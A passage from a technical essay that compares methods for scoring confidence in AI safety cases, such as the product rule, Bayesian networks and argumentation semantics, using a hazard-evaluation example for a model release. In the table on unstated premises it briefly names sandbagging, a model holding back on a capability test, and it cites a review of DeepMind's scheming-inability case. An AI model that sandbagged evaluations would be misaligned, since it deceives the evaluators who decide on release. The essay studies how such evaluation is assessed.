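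Leaving D aside for now, E1 gives h1 a probability of 0.9 in the example, and E2 gives h2 a probability of 0.8. No test bears on h3, so the assessor has to choose its probability. With h3 at 0.5, the product rule gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the sum of doubts gives 1 − (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.20. C cannot be more probable than its least probable premise, so its probability lies between 0.20 and 0.50, however the premises depend on each other. DF-QuAD gave 0.99 on the same two evaluations.

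The 0.5 is a choice and not a finding, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Value chosen for h3 | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

A probability of 0.5 can reflect either mixed test results or no tests at all, which is one reason Herd and colleagues record uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief.

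If D reduces the probability of h1 to 0.61, as calculated earlier, the product falls further, to 0.24, and the lower bound falls to 0. The assumption that three acceptable risks make an acceptable total is another factor. Without D, a probability of 0.95 for this assumption would lower the product from 0.36 to 0.34 and the lower bound from 0.20 to 0.15.

### A fragment of the cyber case

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to part of the branch on novel attacks. They took the claim that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days, and divided it into three:

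- monitoring detects any novel attack within one day;
- staff update the safety case within five days of detection;
- the company takes the system offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false.

A side-claim adds that these steps follow one another without delay.

For illustration, they assumed that the evidence gives the three claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.43, but each claim also depends on a side-claim, for example that a successful shutdown drill is representative of a real emergency. Including the side-claims lowers the three probabilities to 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56, and the product rule then gives about 0.2. The doubts add up to 1.15, which is more than 1, so the sum-of-doubts method gives 0.

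Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence. The fragment has seven components: three links from evidence to claim, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delay. If all seven have the same probability p, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95 and the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95. Both give p of about 99.3%. They conjecture that this level of confidence would be very hard to reach for claims about future events, and one of the seven components amounts to a prediction that a company will follow its emergency protocol under pressure. The complete safety case is also much larger than this fragment, and if it had 50 components, each would need a probability of about 99.9%.

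The 0.2 is probably too low for the claim as worded, because both rules estimate the chance that the developer meets every deadline, which is stricter than the claim requires. If monitoring took two days and the update took three, the developer would miss the first deadline but could still have the system offline within a week.

Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the fragment in 2025 and defended the product rule on different grounds. The time limit for updating the case starts at detection, and the one for shutdown starts when the safety claim fails, so each estimate is already conditional on the previous step succeeding. Multiplying the estimates therefore applies the chain rule, which does not require independence, and the result, about 21.8%, is exact for those inputs. Assessors can avoid assuming independence elsewhere by asking "if h1 is true, how likely is h2?" instead of estimating each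 premise separately.

### Larger cases get lower scores

In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby show how quickly confidence falls as an argument gets taller. Suppose each claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, and everything at the bottom has a probability of 0.99. The product rule gives 0.96 one level up, 0.85 at the second level, about 0.53 at the third, and less than 0.08 at the fourth, where the argument has 256 items at its base. The sum of doubts gives 0.96, 0.84, 0.36 and 0 for the same levels.

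Both rules depend only on the items at the bottom of the argument, not on the structure above them. Removing an item therefore never lowers the result, and normally raises it. If the developer deleted h3 from the example, the product would double from 0.36 to 0.72, although the model would be no safer. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this in their 2024 paper. They reply that the remaining premises would no longer establish C, so a reviewer checking the logic should reject the shortened argument. For h3, this works only if the reviewer notices that it is missing.

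A thorough case can also score worse than a careless one, because each extra step adds doubt. For example, the aviation software standard DO-178C requires developers of the most critical systems to check code against detailed requirements, and the detailed requirements against high-level ones. Developers of less critical systems can check code directly against the high-level requirements. The longer route deserves more confidence because each step is easier to justify, but the extra step can lower its score. Bloomfield and Rushby allow an assessor to adjust for this by multiplying the result by a factor. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to reproduce, and suggest that assessors should at least have to justify them.

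Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values "carry little significance" and recommend using them to compare arguments or decide where to direct effort. The product rule is sensible for the second purpose. Raising h3 from 0.5 to 0.6 would take C from 0.36 to 0.43, while the same improvement to h2 would take it only to 0.405. Under DF-QuAD, by contrast, the best use of effort was more work on E2. The sum of doubts gives no reason to prioritize one doubt over another, because reducing any of them by 0.1 raises the bound by 0.1.

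### Bayesian networks and shared causes

Premises in a safety case often share causes of failure. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring, updating the case and shutting down the system might all depend on the same budget and team. A Bayesian network represents these dependencies. Each node is an uncertain fact, and arrows run from a fact to others that depend on it. Each node has a table that lists its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes pointing to it. Software then calculates the probability of any fact given what the assessor knows about the others.

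Suppose the same team ran E1 and E2, and the assessor thinks there is a 0.8 chance that its methods were good. If they were, the assessor would put h1 at 0.98 and h2 at 0.90. If they were bad, the values would be 0.58 and 0.40. Averaged over both possibilities, h1 is still at 0.9 and h2 at 0.8, but the probability that both are true is

0.8 × 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.58 × 0.40 = 0.75

The product rule gives 0.72. The shared cause raises the result above 0.72 because it makes the two premises more likely to fail together, which leaves a larger chance that neither fails. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby consider it reasonable to expect any good estimate to lie between the sum-of-doubts and product results, but the result here is higher than both. Dependence can also lower the result. If the team improved E1 by taking time from E2, the result could fall below 0.72, though never below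 the sum-of-doubts bound of 0.70.

A network can also use a test result to revise the estimated quality of the test, which neither simple rule can do. In the earlier calculation for E1, the assessor gave a 0.6 chance that the evaluators failed to draw out the model's full ability. A low score should raise that chance to 0.73, because a poor evaluation produces a low score whether or not the model is dangerous.

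These advantages require more inputs. The small network above needs five probabilities for h1 and h2, while the product rule needs two. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs a table of eight rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. Assessors can shorten the tables with a "noisy-AND", which assigns one number to each cause instead of one to each combination, but this requires an assumption about how the causes interact.

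Someone also has to decide where to draw the network's arrows. In 2011, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli published a method that derives the network from the safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the argument does not record dependencies between subclaims, so a network copied from it omits them. They recommend simple calculations by default and a hand-built network for steps with complicated dependencies.

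Their example concerns software testing. In the argument diagram, they simply assumed that the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct, was reliable. The network showed that the oracle was a weak point, so they added a check on how testable the specification was. They admit that the probabilities were "plucked from the air", and think the value of such an exercise is in exploring relationships. An AI developer could use a network in the same way to find out how much of its case depends on one elicitation team.

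### Separate arguments for the same claim

Extra premises reduce confidence, but extra arguments for the same premise can increase it. If two arguments fail independently, the premise lacks support only when both fail, so the remaining doubt is the product of their individual doubts. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing leaves a 5% doubt that a program contains no unreachable code and static analysis (examining the code without running it) leaves 10%, so together they leave 0.5%.

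Suppose a second team with different methods tested the model for hacking ability and its result alone supported h1 at 0.8. The combined probability of h1 would be 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. This is the formula DF-QuAD uses to combine supporters, but here it combines only evidence about hacking. C rises only from 0.36 to 0.39, because the second team's work doesn't raise the probability of h3.

If two arguments for a premise share a cause, the second adds less support, as with E1 and E3 earlier, although a shared cause among several premises makes it more likely that they all hold. Bloomfield and Rushby state the arguments' independence as a side-claim and multiply the combined confidence by the probability that the side-claim is true. With 90% confidence in independence, their software example drops from 99.5% to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone. Favourable new evidence should not lower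 confidence. If the arguments turn out not to be independent, the assessor still has the test results, so a better estimate is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

### Checking the logic before the numbers

In a 2016 NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating confidence. Proponents usually demonstrated their method on an example where it gave a plausible answer, and seldom tested it by experiment or against historical cases. When Graydon and Holloway varied those examples, they could get implausible results from every method. In one example, based on a Bayesian network, they cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

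Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods fail because they try to judge an argument's soundness and measure its strength at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check that the premises are enough to establish each conclusion, that the evidence for every premise is good enough to accept it as true, and that no defeater remains unresolved. They calculate probabilities only for cases that pass.

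The order matters most when only one of many premises is weak. Graydon and Holloway describe an argument with 20 subclaims, 19 of them well supported and one hardly supported at all. Averaging the subclaims gives high confidence. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers would refuse to accept the weak subclaim as true, so they would send the case back before anyone calculated an average. They would also send back the example, because h3 has no evidence and D is unanswered. On this view, nobody should have calculated 0.36 or 0.20 for C.

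The logical check cannot replace the calculation either. Suppose reviewers accept any premise with a probability of at least 0.9, and a claim depends on ten independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9. Every premise passes, but the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.35. It therefore makes sense to do both checks. However, Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

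### The 2025 revision

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use. In their December 2025 report, they say that both give very low values for the top claim and largely ignore how the argument works. They now choose a formula according to why a claim has several subclaims. When subclaims are different arguments for the same claim, they multiply the doubts. When each step depends on the one before, as in the cyber fragment, they use the chain rule. When subclaims cover separate hazards, they take an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk.

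In their example, two hazards account for 60% and 30% of the risk, and a remainder accounts for the other 10%. Confidence in the three corresponding subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying this by the 99% confidence in a side-claim, that the list is complete and its parts do not overlap, reduces it to 89.6%.

The equally weighted average for h1, h2 and h3 is 0.73, twice the product. It also exceeds 0.50, the highest probability C can have if it needs all three premises. A weighted average is correct when exactly one of the cases will occur. For example, it works for the claim that a car trip will be safe when the car will meet only one of dry roads, rain or snow. Releasing a model, however, exposes people to all three hazards, and C is false if any premise is false. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their method departs from how probability theory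 normally treats a conjunction. They interpret confidence as the share of possible concerns that the evidence has eliminated, which is useful for tracking progress but differs from the probability that no serious concern remains.

They would also apply the average only after the logical check, which the example fails. But the gap remains for cases that pass the check. For ten hazards with 95% confidence in each, the average is 95%, the product is 60% and the sum-of-doubts bound is 50%. A company that wants to know whether every hazard is under control should use the lower figures.

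Averages also depend on how the developer divides the hazards. Graydon and Holloway give an example with two subclaims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because a natural division leaves little room for such choices and confidence in each smaller part would change. Weighting by risk protects better against this effect, since the ten parts would have to share the original subclaim's weight.

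## Scoring a claim when some of its premises have no evidence

To score C with the product rule, an assessor had to choose a probability for h3, and the result ranged from 0.14 to 0.68 across the values tried above. Two rules for statement graphs replace that choice with a formula. One scores C at 0 until every premise has support. The other gives an untested premise a share of C's own weight, so C scores about 0.75 on the evidence from E1 and E2. The two rules differ in the same way as the two reviewers at the start.

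### Complete, partially complete and incomplete statements

Rago and colleagues sort statements by whether their support reaches all the way down to facts. A fact is a statement that depends on nothing else, such as E2, which is ⟨true, h2⟩. A complete support tree for a statement contains the statement itself and a supporter for every premise of every member. No member of the tree attacks another, and the tree contains nothing it could do without. There are three possibilities:

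- A statement is complete if it has such a tree and so does every statement that supports it, directly or through others.
- It is partially complete if it has a tree, but some statement that supports it does not.
- It is incomplete if it has no tree.

C is incomplete because nothing supports h3. A case with nine hazards tested out of ten would also be incomplete, not partially complete. A claim is partially complete when every premise has a full line of support but some additional argument still has a gap. For example, the developer might fully support h2 with E2 and also cite a panel of experts, on the unsupported assumption that the panel saw all the results. Even if every other gap were closed, that assumption would leave C only partially complete.

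E1, which is ⟨a1, h1⟩, is also incomplete because nothing in the graph supports a1, the assumption that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. To complete C, the developer would therefore need both a test of long autonomous operation and support for a1, perhaps from logs of the elicitation work.

### Scoring only what rests on facts

The stricter rule comes from Jedwabny, Croitoru and Bisquert (2020), in *Gradual Semantics for Logic-Based Bipolar Graphs Using T-(Co)norms*. A T-norm is a function that extends "and" to numbers between 0 and 1, and a T-conorm does the same for "or". The product x × y is a T-norm, and its partner is x + y − x × y, the formula DF-QuAD uses to combine supporters. The minimum and the maximum are another such pair. With the product, the calculation has three steps:

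1. Multiply the weights of all the statements in each complete support tree.
2. Combine the trees that attack it with the "or" formula, and multiply the tree's value by 1 minus the result.
3. If the statement has several trees, combine their values with the "or" formula.

C has no complete support tree, so there is nothing to combine and its strength is 0.

Suppose the developer fills the gaps by testing long autonomous operation (E4, weight 0.7, supporting h3) and filing elicitation logs that support a1 with weight 1. C then has one tree, worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.25. D attacks E1 inside that tree and cuts the value to 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. Even perfect evidence for all three premises would give C only 0.5, because C's own weight of 0.5 is one of the factors. A company that used this rule with a release threshold of 0.75 could never release a model whose top claim started at 0.5 and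 had one line of support per premise.

Two other effects are harder to defend. If the developer adds a second hacking test with the same weight as E1 and its own complete support, C gains a second tree that differs from the first only in that test. The "or" formula treats the trees as independent, so C rises from 0.25 to 0.44, although the new test provides no evidence about biological risk or long autonomous operation. Combining the two hacking tests before multiplying would give 0.28.

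The rule also doesn't account for answers to objections, because it uses each attacking tree's original value even when that tree is itself attacked. Suppose D rests on the stated premise that the evaluators used weak prompts, and someone has evidence for that premise. If the developer then proves the premise false, D's strength falls to 0, but C stays at 0.10. A safety case built by raising and refuting defeaters would still lose strength for every refuted defeater. Rago and colleagues prove that the same fault occurs in a smaller graph, where an attacker with a strength of 0 still halves the strength of its target.

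### Sharing the weight among the premises

The alternative that Rago and colleagues propose is the dialectical conjunction semantics. It scores each premise as if the premise were a node in its own small QBAF, and it can use any of the rules for QBAFs to do so. For a statement with weight w and n premises, the steps are:

1. Start every premise at the nth root of w.
2. Raise or lower each premise with the chosen QBAF rule, using only the statements that support or attack that premise.
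3. Multiply the premise scores.

The root is there so that n untouched premises multiply back to w. C has a weight of 0.5 and three premises, so each starts at the cube root of 0.5, which is 0.794. With DF-QuAD as the chosen rule, each premise score moves towards 1 by a fraction equal to the strength of its support:

| Premise | Support | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | E1 (0.9, or 0.36 with D) | 0.794 + 0.206 × 0.9 = 0.979 | 0.794 + 0.206 × 0.36 = 0.868 |
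| h2 | E2 (0.8) | 0.794 + 0.206 × 0.8 = 0.959 | 0.959 |
| h3 | None | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| C (product) | | 0.745 | 0.66 |

D matters more here than it did in the four-node graph, because the biological test cannot make up for a doubtful hacking test when the premises' scores are multiplied. Rago and colleagues prove that the two methods give identical scores when every statement in a graph has at most one premise.

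Quadratic energy gives C a score of 0.61 without D and 0.59 with it. The choice between quadratic energy and DF-QuAD matters more if someone shows for certain that h3 is false. C then scores 0 under DF-QuAD but still scores 0.31 under quadratic energy. That is unacceptable for a claim that needs all its premises, so the rest of this section uses DF-QuAD.

The paper's own example is an argument about the climate. A statement with weight 0.8 concludes that humans cause climate change, from the premises that CO2 emissions are rising and that global temperatures are rising. A fact with weight 0.9 supports the emissions premise and a fact with weight 0.6 supports the temperature premise. An objection with weight 0.7 attacks the emissions premise on the ground that CO2 measurements are unreliable, and nothing supports that ground. The T-norm rule gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.432. Dialectical conjunction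 starts both premises at √0.8 = 0.894, raises them to 0.916 and 0.958, and gives 0.877. (A later example in the paper lists the objection's weight as 0.8, but only 0.7 reproduces the 0.877.)

This example is weaker evidence about missing premises than it looks, because most of the gap between the two scores comes from how each rule handles weights, and very little comes from incomplete information. The main statement is complete, since both its premises rest on facts. Only the objection is incomplete. The T-norm rule sets it to 0 and dialectical conjunction counts it at its full 0.7, yet the T-norm rule gives the lower score. Without the objection, dialectical conjunction would give 0.95 and the T-norm rule would still give 0.432.

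### Changing the number of hazards and the weight

The score of 0.745 depends on choices that have nothing to do with the evaluations. The table changes one thing at a time, leaving D out:

| Change to the example | Score of C |
|---|---|
| None | 0.745 |
| Ten premises, of which E1 and E2 support two | 0.56 |
| No evaluations, with any number of premises | 0.50 |
| C has a weight of 0.1 | 0.39 |
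| C has a weight of 0.9 | 0.96 |
| The developer deletes h3 from the list | 0.91 |
| The developer splits h2 into ten premises, all supported by E2 | 0.84 |
| Strong evidence (0.9) shows that h3 is false | 0.07 |

With ten premises, eight of them untested, C still scores above the 0.5 it would have had with no evaluations. With a hundred premises and the same two tests, it would score 0.51. As long as nothing attacks the premises, C cannot score below its weight, however many hazards are untested. The factor for each untested hazard also rises with the number of premises, from 0.79 (the cube root of 0.5) with three to 0.93 (the tenth root) with ten.

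The rows for weights of 0.1 and 0.9 show how much the floor contributes, because they use the same evaluations but would fall on opposite sides of a release threshold of 0.75. An assessor who chose 0.9 because the developer has a good record would be using that record in place of the missing test, since h3 alone would start at 0.965.

Deleting h3 raises the score by 0.17 and splitting h2 raises it by 0.09, though neither change makes the model safer. Splitting h2 raises the score because the weight is then shared among twelve premises instead of three, so a smaller part of it depends on h3. The T-norm rule gives 0 in every row except the one without h3, where it gives 0.36 if the assessor takes a1 as given. A developer who leaves a hazard off the list therefore gains even more under the T-norm rule than under dialectical conjunction.

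One remedy is to make assessors choose a starting value for each premise separately. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* gives weights to the assumptions but not to the arguments built from them. The example here borrows only that idea. Suppose h1 and h2 start at 0.5, h3 starts at 0.2, and the other steps stay as they were. C then scores 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.17. With h3 at 0.5, it would score 0.43. The result is as sensitive to the choice of starting value as the product rule was, but this method needs no cube root, and a reviewer can see the number for h3 and ask where it came from.

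### Provability and stability

Each rule follows a principle about missing evidence. Jedwabny and colleagues use one they call provability, under which a statement has strength 0 if any of its premises has no supporter. They argue that the inference would be "unjustified under any presumption for the given graph". They point out that the Euler-based rule breaks this principle, and give a case in which a statement keeps a strength of 1 even though one of its three premises is unsupported.

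The rules for QBAFs satisfy stability, which means that a statement keeps its initial weight if nothing supports or attacks it. Rago and colleagues apply this property to statement graphs because it gives every statement a starting point, even if its premises have no support yet.

No rule can satisfy both provability and stability. Suppose a graph contains only the statement ⟨b, a⟩, with a weight of 0.5. Provability requires the statement to have a strength of 0 because its premise b has no supporter. Stability requires a strength of 0.5 because the statement itself has no supporters or attackers. The same contradiction arises for any weight above 0. Rago and colleagues avoid it by weakening provability, so that a statement with an unsupported premise must score 0 only if its weight is 0.

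They check four structured rules and two rules for QBAFs against 13 properties. The two T-norm rules have the same results as each other, and so do DF-QuAD and quadratic energy in their plain form. A dash means the property does not apply to a rule that ignores premises.

| Property | T-norm rules | Dialectical conjunction with DF-QuAD | Dialectical conjunction with quadratic energy | Plain DF-QuAD and quadratic energy |
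|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directionality: unconnected statements have no effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewriting: splitting one step into two does not change the strength | Yes | No | No | – |
| Provability | Yes | No | No | – |
| Weak provability | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Stability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neutrality: a supporter or attacker of strength 0 has no effect | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
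| Attacked premise: a new attacker never helps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supported premise: a new supporter never hurts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weakened premise: a stronger attacker never helps | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strengthened premise: a stronger supporter never hurts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bottom-strength premise: one premise that is certainly false gives 0 | Yes | Yes | No | – |
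| Top-strength premises: premises that are all certain give 1 | No | Yes | No | – |
| Mirroring: opposite premises give strengths that add up to 1 | No | Yes | Yes | – |

Dialectical conjunction with DF-QuAD has the most entries marked "Yes", and Rago and colleagues recommend it where information is incomplete. But the number of entries is a poor guide here, because they added most of the properties themselves, and several reflect the disputed view that a weight is a starting point. For a safety case, the two properties that this rule fails matter more. Provability corresponds to the reviewer's demand for evidence, and a developer could exploit a consequence of the rule's failure to satisfy rewriting.

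### Untested steps that raise the score

Safety cases have many layers, and a claim near the top usually rests on other claims. Adding a layer can raise a claim's score without any new evidence. Suppose the developer has run no evaluations, and C, with its three premises, scores 0.5. The developer then inserts a claim K, "the listed risks are acceptable", which follows from h1, h2 and h3, and makes C depend on K alone. If K also has a weight of 0.5, its strength stays at 0.5 because there is no evidence for or against its premises. K then counts as support for C, which rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Another layer of the same kind raises C to 0.875. If K has a weight of 1, C scores 1.

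Dialectical conjunction treats the weight on K as credit for the premises before any evidence arrives. An assessor who instead reads the weight as the soundness of the step could easily make the mistake of setting it to 1 when the step is true by definition, such as the claim in the cyber template that every attack is either conventional or novel. The T-norm rule suits that reading much better, because a sound step multiplies the tree's score by 1 and leaves it unchanged.

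Rago and colleagues report a milder version in the climate example. They replace the emissions premise with "extreme weather events are increasing", which they derive from rising emissions by a step with a weight of 1. The score rises from 0.877 to 0.957, and the objection about CO2 measurements no longer has any effect. The T-norm rule gives 0.432 both times. Rago and colleagues accept the difference because they think further statements, even incomplete ones, should strengthen a claim. They also note that when people argue, a longer chain of reasoning can be weaker or stronger than a short one. That may be right for modelling a debate, but in a safety case an extra claim without evidence is one more thing that could be false.

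The problem follows from the principles, so a better formula would not remove it. Suppose there is no evidence for b, and the statements ⟨b, a⟩, ⟨b, c⟩ and ⟨c, a⟩ have weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Stability gives the first statement a strength of 0.5 and the second a strength of 1. Since the second makes c certain, the property of top-strength premises gives the third a strength of 1, but Rewriting would require the first and third to have equal strength. Any rule that keeps the weight of a statement whose premises have no evidence, and lets certain premises produce a certain conclusion, will therefore score a higher when it is reached from b through c than when it is reached from b directly.

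An assessor can avoid the faults described above by changing the weights. If every claim that rests on premises has a weight of 0, and only evaluations and objections have positive weights, each premise of C starts at 0 and takes its score entirely from the evidence. C scores 0 while h3 is untested. Once E4 is added, C scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50 without D and 0.20 with D, and inserting K changes nothing. A refuted defeater no longer lowers the score, and a second hacking test raises only h1. This version of dialectical conjunction is as strict as the T-norm rule about h3, but it is still lenient about a1, because E1 keeps its 0.9 until someone attacks that assumption.

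### Zero or a default

The two rules were designed for different kinds of gap. Jedwabny and colleagues work with databases of facts and rules that software searches for answers. In their example, the database records that a dog called Oscar was found alone, wears a collar and has a GPS tracker, and the question is whether to keep him. If nothing in the database supports a premise, the software cannot reach the conclusion, so 0 is the natural result. Rago and colleagues designed their rule for debates, including ones that software extracts from text. A premise missing from a debate is usually one the speaker thought too obvious to state, so rejecting the whole argument would be a mistake.

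With an untested hazard, the developer knows that the premise matters but has not found out whether it is true. Such a premise can turn out to be false, as happened with the long-horizon model to which OpenAI paused access.

A score of 0 fits the burden of proof in a safety case, where the reviewer presumes the system unsafe, and it agrees with Assurance 2.0, which would mark C as unsupported. It also gives the developer a reason to test h3. Suppose the release threshold is 0.7. With dialectical conjunction and a weight of 0.5, C passes at 0.745 without a test of h3. A good result with a strength of 0.9 would raise C to 0.92 without changing the decision, while an equally strong bad result would lower it to 0.07 and stop the release, so a developer who cares only about passing has a reason not to test h3. Under the T-norm rule, testing h3 is the only honest way to score above 0.

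Scoring a case zero whenever a premise has no evidence discards the evidence for its other premises. A case with two strong tests, a case with nine of ten hazards tested and a case with no tests all receive the same score, so nobody can use it to track progress or compare two models. The score is also the same whether h3 is untested or a test has shown it to be false, whereas dialectical conjunction gives 0.745 for the first and 0.07 for the second. Nearly every real case would score zero, because it rests on some assumption like a1 that nobody has supported. The easiest way to raise the score would then be to rewrite the assumption as a fact or delete it, which would hide the weakness from reviewers.

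Scoring an unsupported statement as 0 can also help the developer when the statement is an objection. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the evaluators used weak prompts but cannot prove it, because only the developer has the logs. Under the T-norm rule, this version of D has a strength of 0 and drops out of the calculation. Under dialectical conjunction, it counts at its weight of 0.6. A cautious reviewer would want provability for the developer's claims and stability for the objections, but neither rule treats the two differently. An assessor can do so with the weights described above, by giving claims a weight of 0 and objections a positive weight.

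On balance, a default is defensible for ranking the remaining work, provided that everyone can see it, but much less so for deciding about release. The default gives the developer credit for a hazard on which there is no information, and its value, 0.794, is almost the same as the weight of E2, which represents an actual evaluation.

### Reporting each premise or capping the score

The simplest way to avoid the dilemma is not to combine the premises. The three cases below all score 0.75 to two decimal places under dialectical conjunction, and a decision-maker should treat them very differently:

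| Case | Weight of C | Evidence for h1 | Evidence for h2 | Evidence for h3 | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good tests | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | None | 0.75 |
| Three mediocre tests | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No tests, optimistic assessor | 0.75 | None | None | None | 0.75 |

The evidence columns show only the strength of the supporting tests. Printing the calculated premise scores instead would be a mistake, because h3 would appear as 0.794 and look tested. In the original example, D would change the entry for h1 from 0.9 to 0.36, and a reader would see both problems at once.

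Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as the absence of doubt, and his eliminative method keeps each remaining doubt visible. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which translates Assurance 2.0 cases into logic programs, follows the view that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement" and considers positive support, negative arguments and leftover doubts separately. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that the case did not analyze how critical each claim was or how much confidence it needed. It recommends that reviewers ask a developer for its confidence in the top claim, or at least in the parts it considers weakest, and ideally decide for themselves which parts are weakest before reading the answer.

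A list of premises for a full safety case may have dozens of entries, and the developer decides how to divide them. Somebody also has to turn the list into a decision, so a company might prefer a single capped score.

If C's score is capped at its own weight, C cannot score above 0.5 while any premise lacks evidence. In the example, C scores 0.5 with or without D, and it would score the same whether nine of ten hazards had been tested or none. Any release threshold above 0.5 then blocks release until every premise has some evidence, and a reader learns no more from the score than from a statement that h3 is untested. The cap is also too easy to remove, because a token test of h3 with a strength of 0.01 gives every premise some evidence and raises C from 0.5 to 0.75.

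Capping the score at coverage, the share of hazards with a test, would limit the example's score to 0.67. D would then make almost no difference, because the score with D is 0.66. The cap is strict when most hazards are untested (testing two out of ten gives a cap of 0.2) but ineffective when the list is long and nearly all of it has been tested. With nine out of ten hazards tested at 0.9, the uncapped score is 0.88, below the cap of 0.9, so a company with a release threshold of 0.75 would release a model with one untested hazard.

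A minimum for each premise works better than either cap. If the company requires evidence with a strength of at least 0.7 for every premise, the example fails on h3, and with D in the graph it also fails on h1. Adding a token test or dividing h2 into ten parts does not help the developer. The 0.7 is invented, and there is no track record for setting a better figure. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* objects to methods shown only on a plausible example. That objection also applies to dialectical conjunction, which its inventors demonstrate on what they call a toy example, and to the caps tried here.

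Any such minimum needs a procedure for exceptions, because a company may decide to release with h3 untested. Barrett and colleagues explain that under Assurance 2.0, once a developer has accepted a doubt as a residual risk, assessors ignore it when they weigh the evidence. Treating h3 as true in this way would raise C from 0.745 to 0.94, more than most evaluations could. The reviewers of DeepMind's case say that someone must have assessed, communicated and accepted the risk, and that reviewers may wish to make their own estimate before they read the developer's. DeepMind had named defeaters to its own case but argued that the case would hold in the near future, so the reviewers had to assume that the company regarded those defeaters as acceptable residual risks. The list's entry for h3 should remain "none", next to the name of the person who accepted the risk and the reasons for accepting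 it.

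## Recovering unstated premises and allowing for unknown objections

A score can reflect a gap only if someone has written down the premise that lacks evidence. The missing test for h3 affected the scores in the previous section because C lists h3 as a premise, and the scores would have been higher without it. Reviewers therefore need ways to find a developer's unstated premises and to allow for objections that nobody has settled or even raised.

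Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, 2016) uses Anthony Hunter's definition, in which the stated premises do not entail the claim but would if one added premises that the speaker takes to be common knowledge. In Hunter's example, John tells his wife to take an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain, and leaves out the rule that people should take umbrellas when rain is predicted.

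A safety case might argue that a model lacks a skill because it failed a test. This inference assumes, without stating it, that the model made a full effort and that the evaluators gave it adequate tools. Unstated premises can be harmless in everyday conversation, but here they are the premises most likely to be false.

### How the completion changes the objections

Logic-based methods usually recover unstated premises by abduction, which means searching a store of formulas for a set that entails the claim when added to the stated premises. Usually more than one set does. Let *low* stand for "the model scored low on E1", *skill* for "the model can hack", *effort* for "the model tried its hardest" and *tools* for "the evaluators gave it adequate tools". The developer states *low* and concludes ¬*skill*. Each row of the table adds premises that make this conclusion follow, and shows which of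 three objections would then attack the argument.

| Added premises | D: the tools were inadequate | Sandbagging: the model held back | B: a demonstration that the model can hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *low* → ¬*skill* | No attack | No attack | Attack |
| *effort*; (*skill* ∧ *effort*) → ¬*low* | No attack | Attack | Attack |
| *effort*; *tools*; (*skill* ∧ *effort* ∧ *tools*) → ¬*low* | Attack | Attack | Attack |

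The entries use the definition of attack from *Elucidating Arguments Maps in Propositional Logic* (Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, 2026), in which an objection attacks an argument if its claim entails that the argument's premises cannot all be true. The first completion leaves a reviewer almost nothing to attack. The objection that the tools were poor does not contradict the rule "if the score is low, the model lacks the skill". To contradict it, the reviewer would have to show that the model scored low and can still hack, but whether the model can hack is what the test was meant to find out.

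The choice of completion also changes the score. With either of the first two, D does not apply, so E1 keeps its weight of 0.9 and C scores 0.745 under dialectical conjunction. With the third, D applies and C scores 0.66. If the company releases models that score above 0.7, its decision depends on how someone words a premise that the developer left unstated.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) notes a long-standing objection to judging completions by validity. Adding a conditional from an argument's premises to its conclusion, as the first row does, makes any argument valid, so validity cannot distinguish a faithful completion from an empty one.

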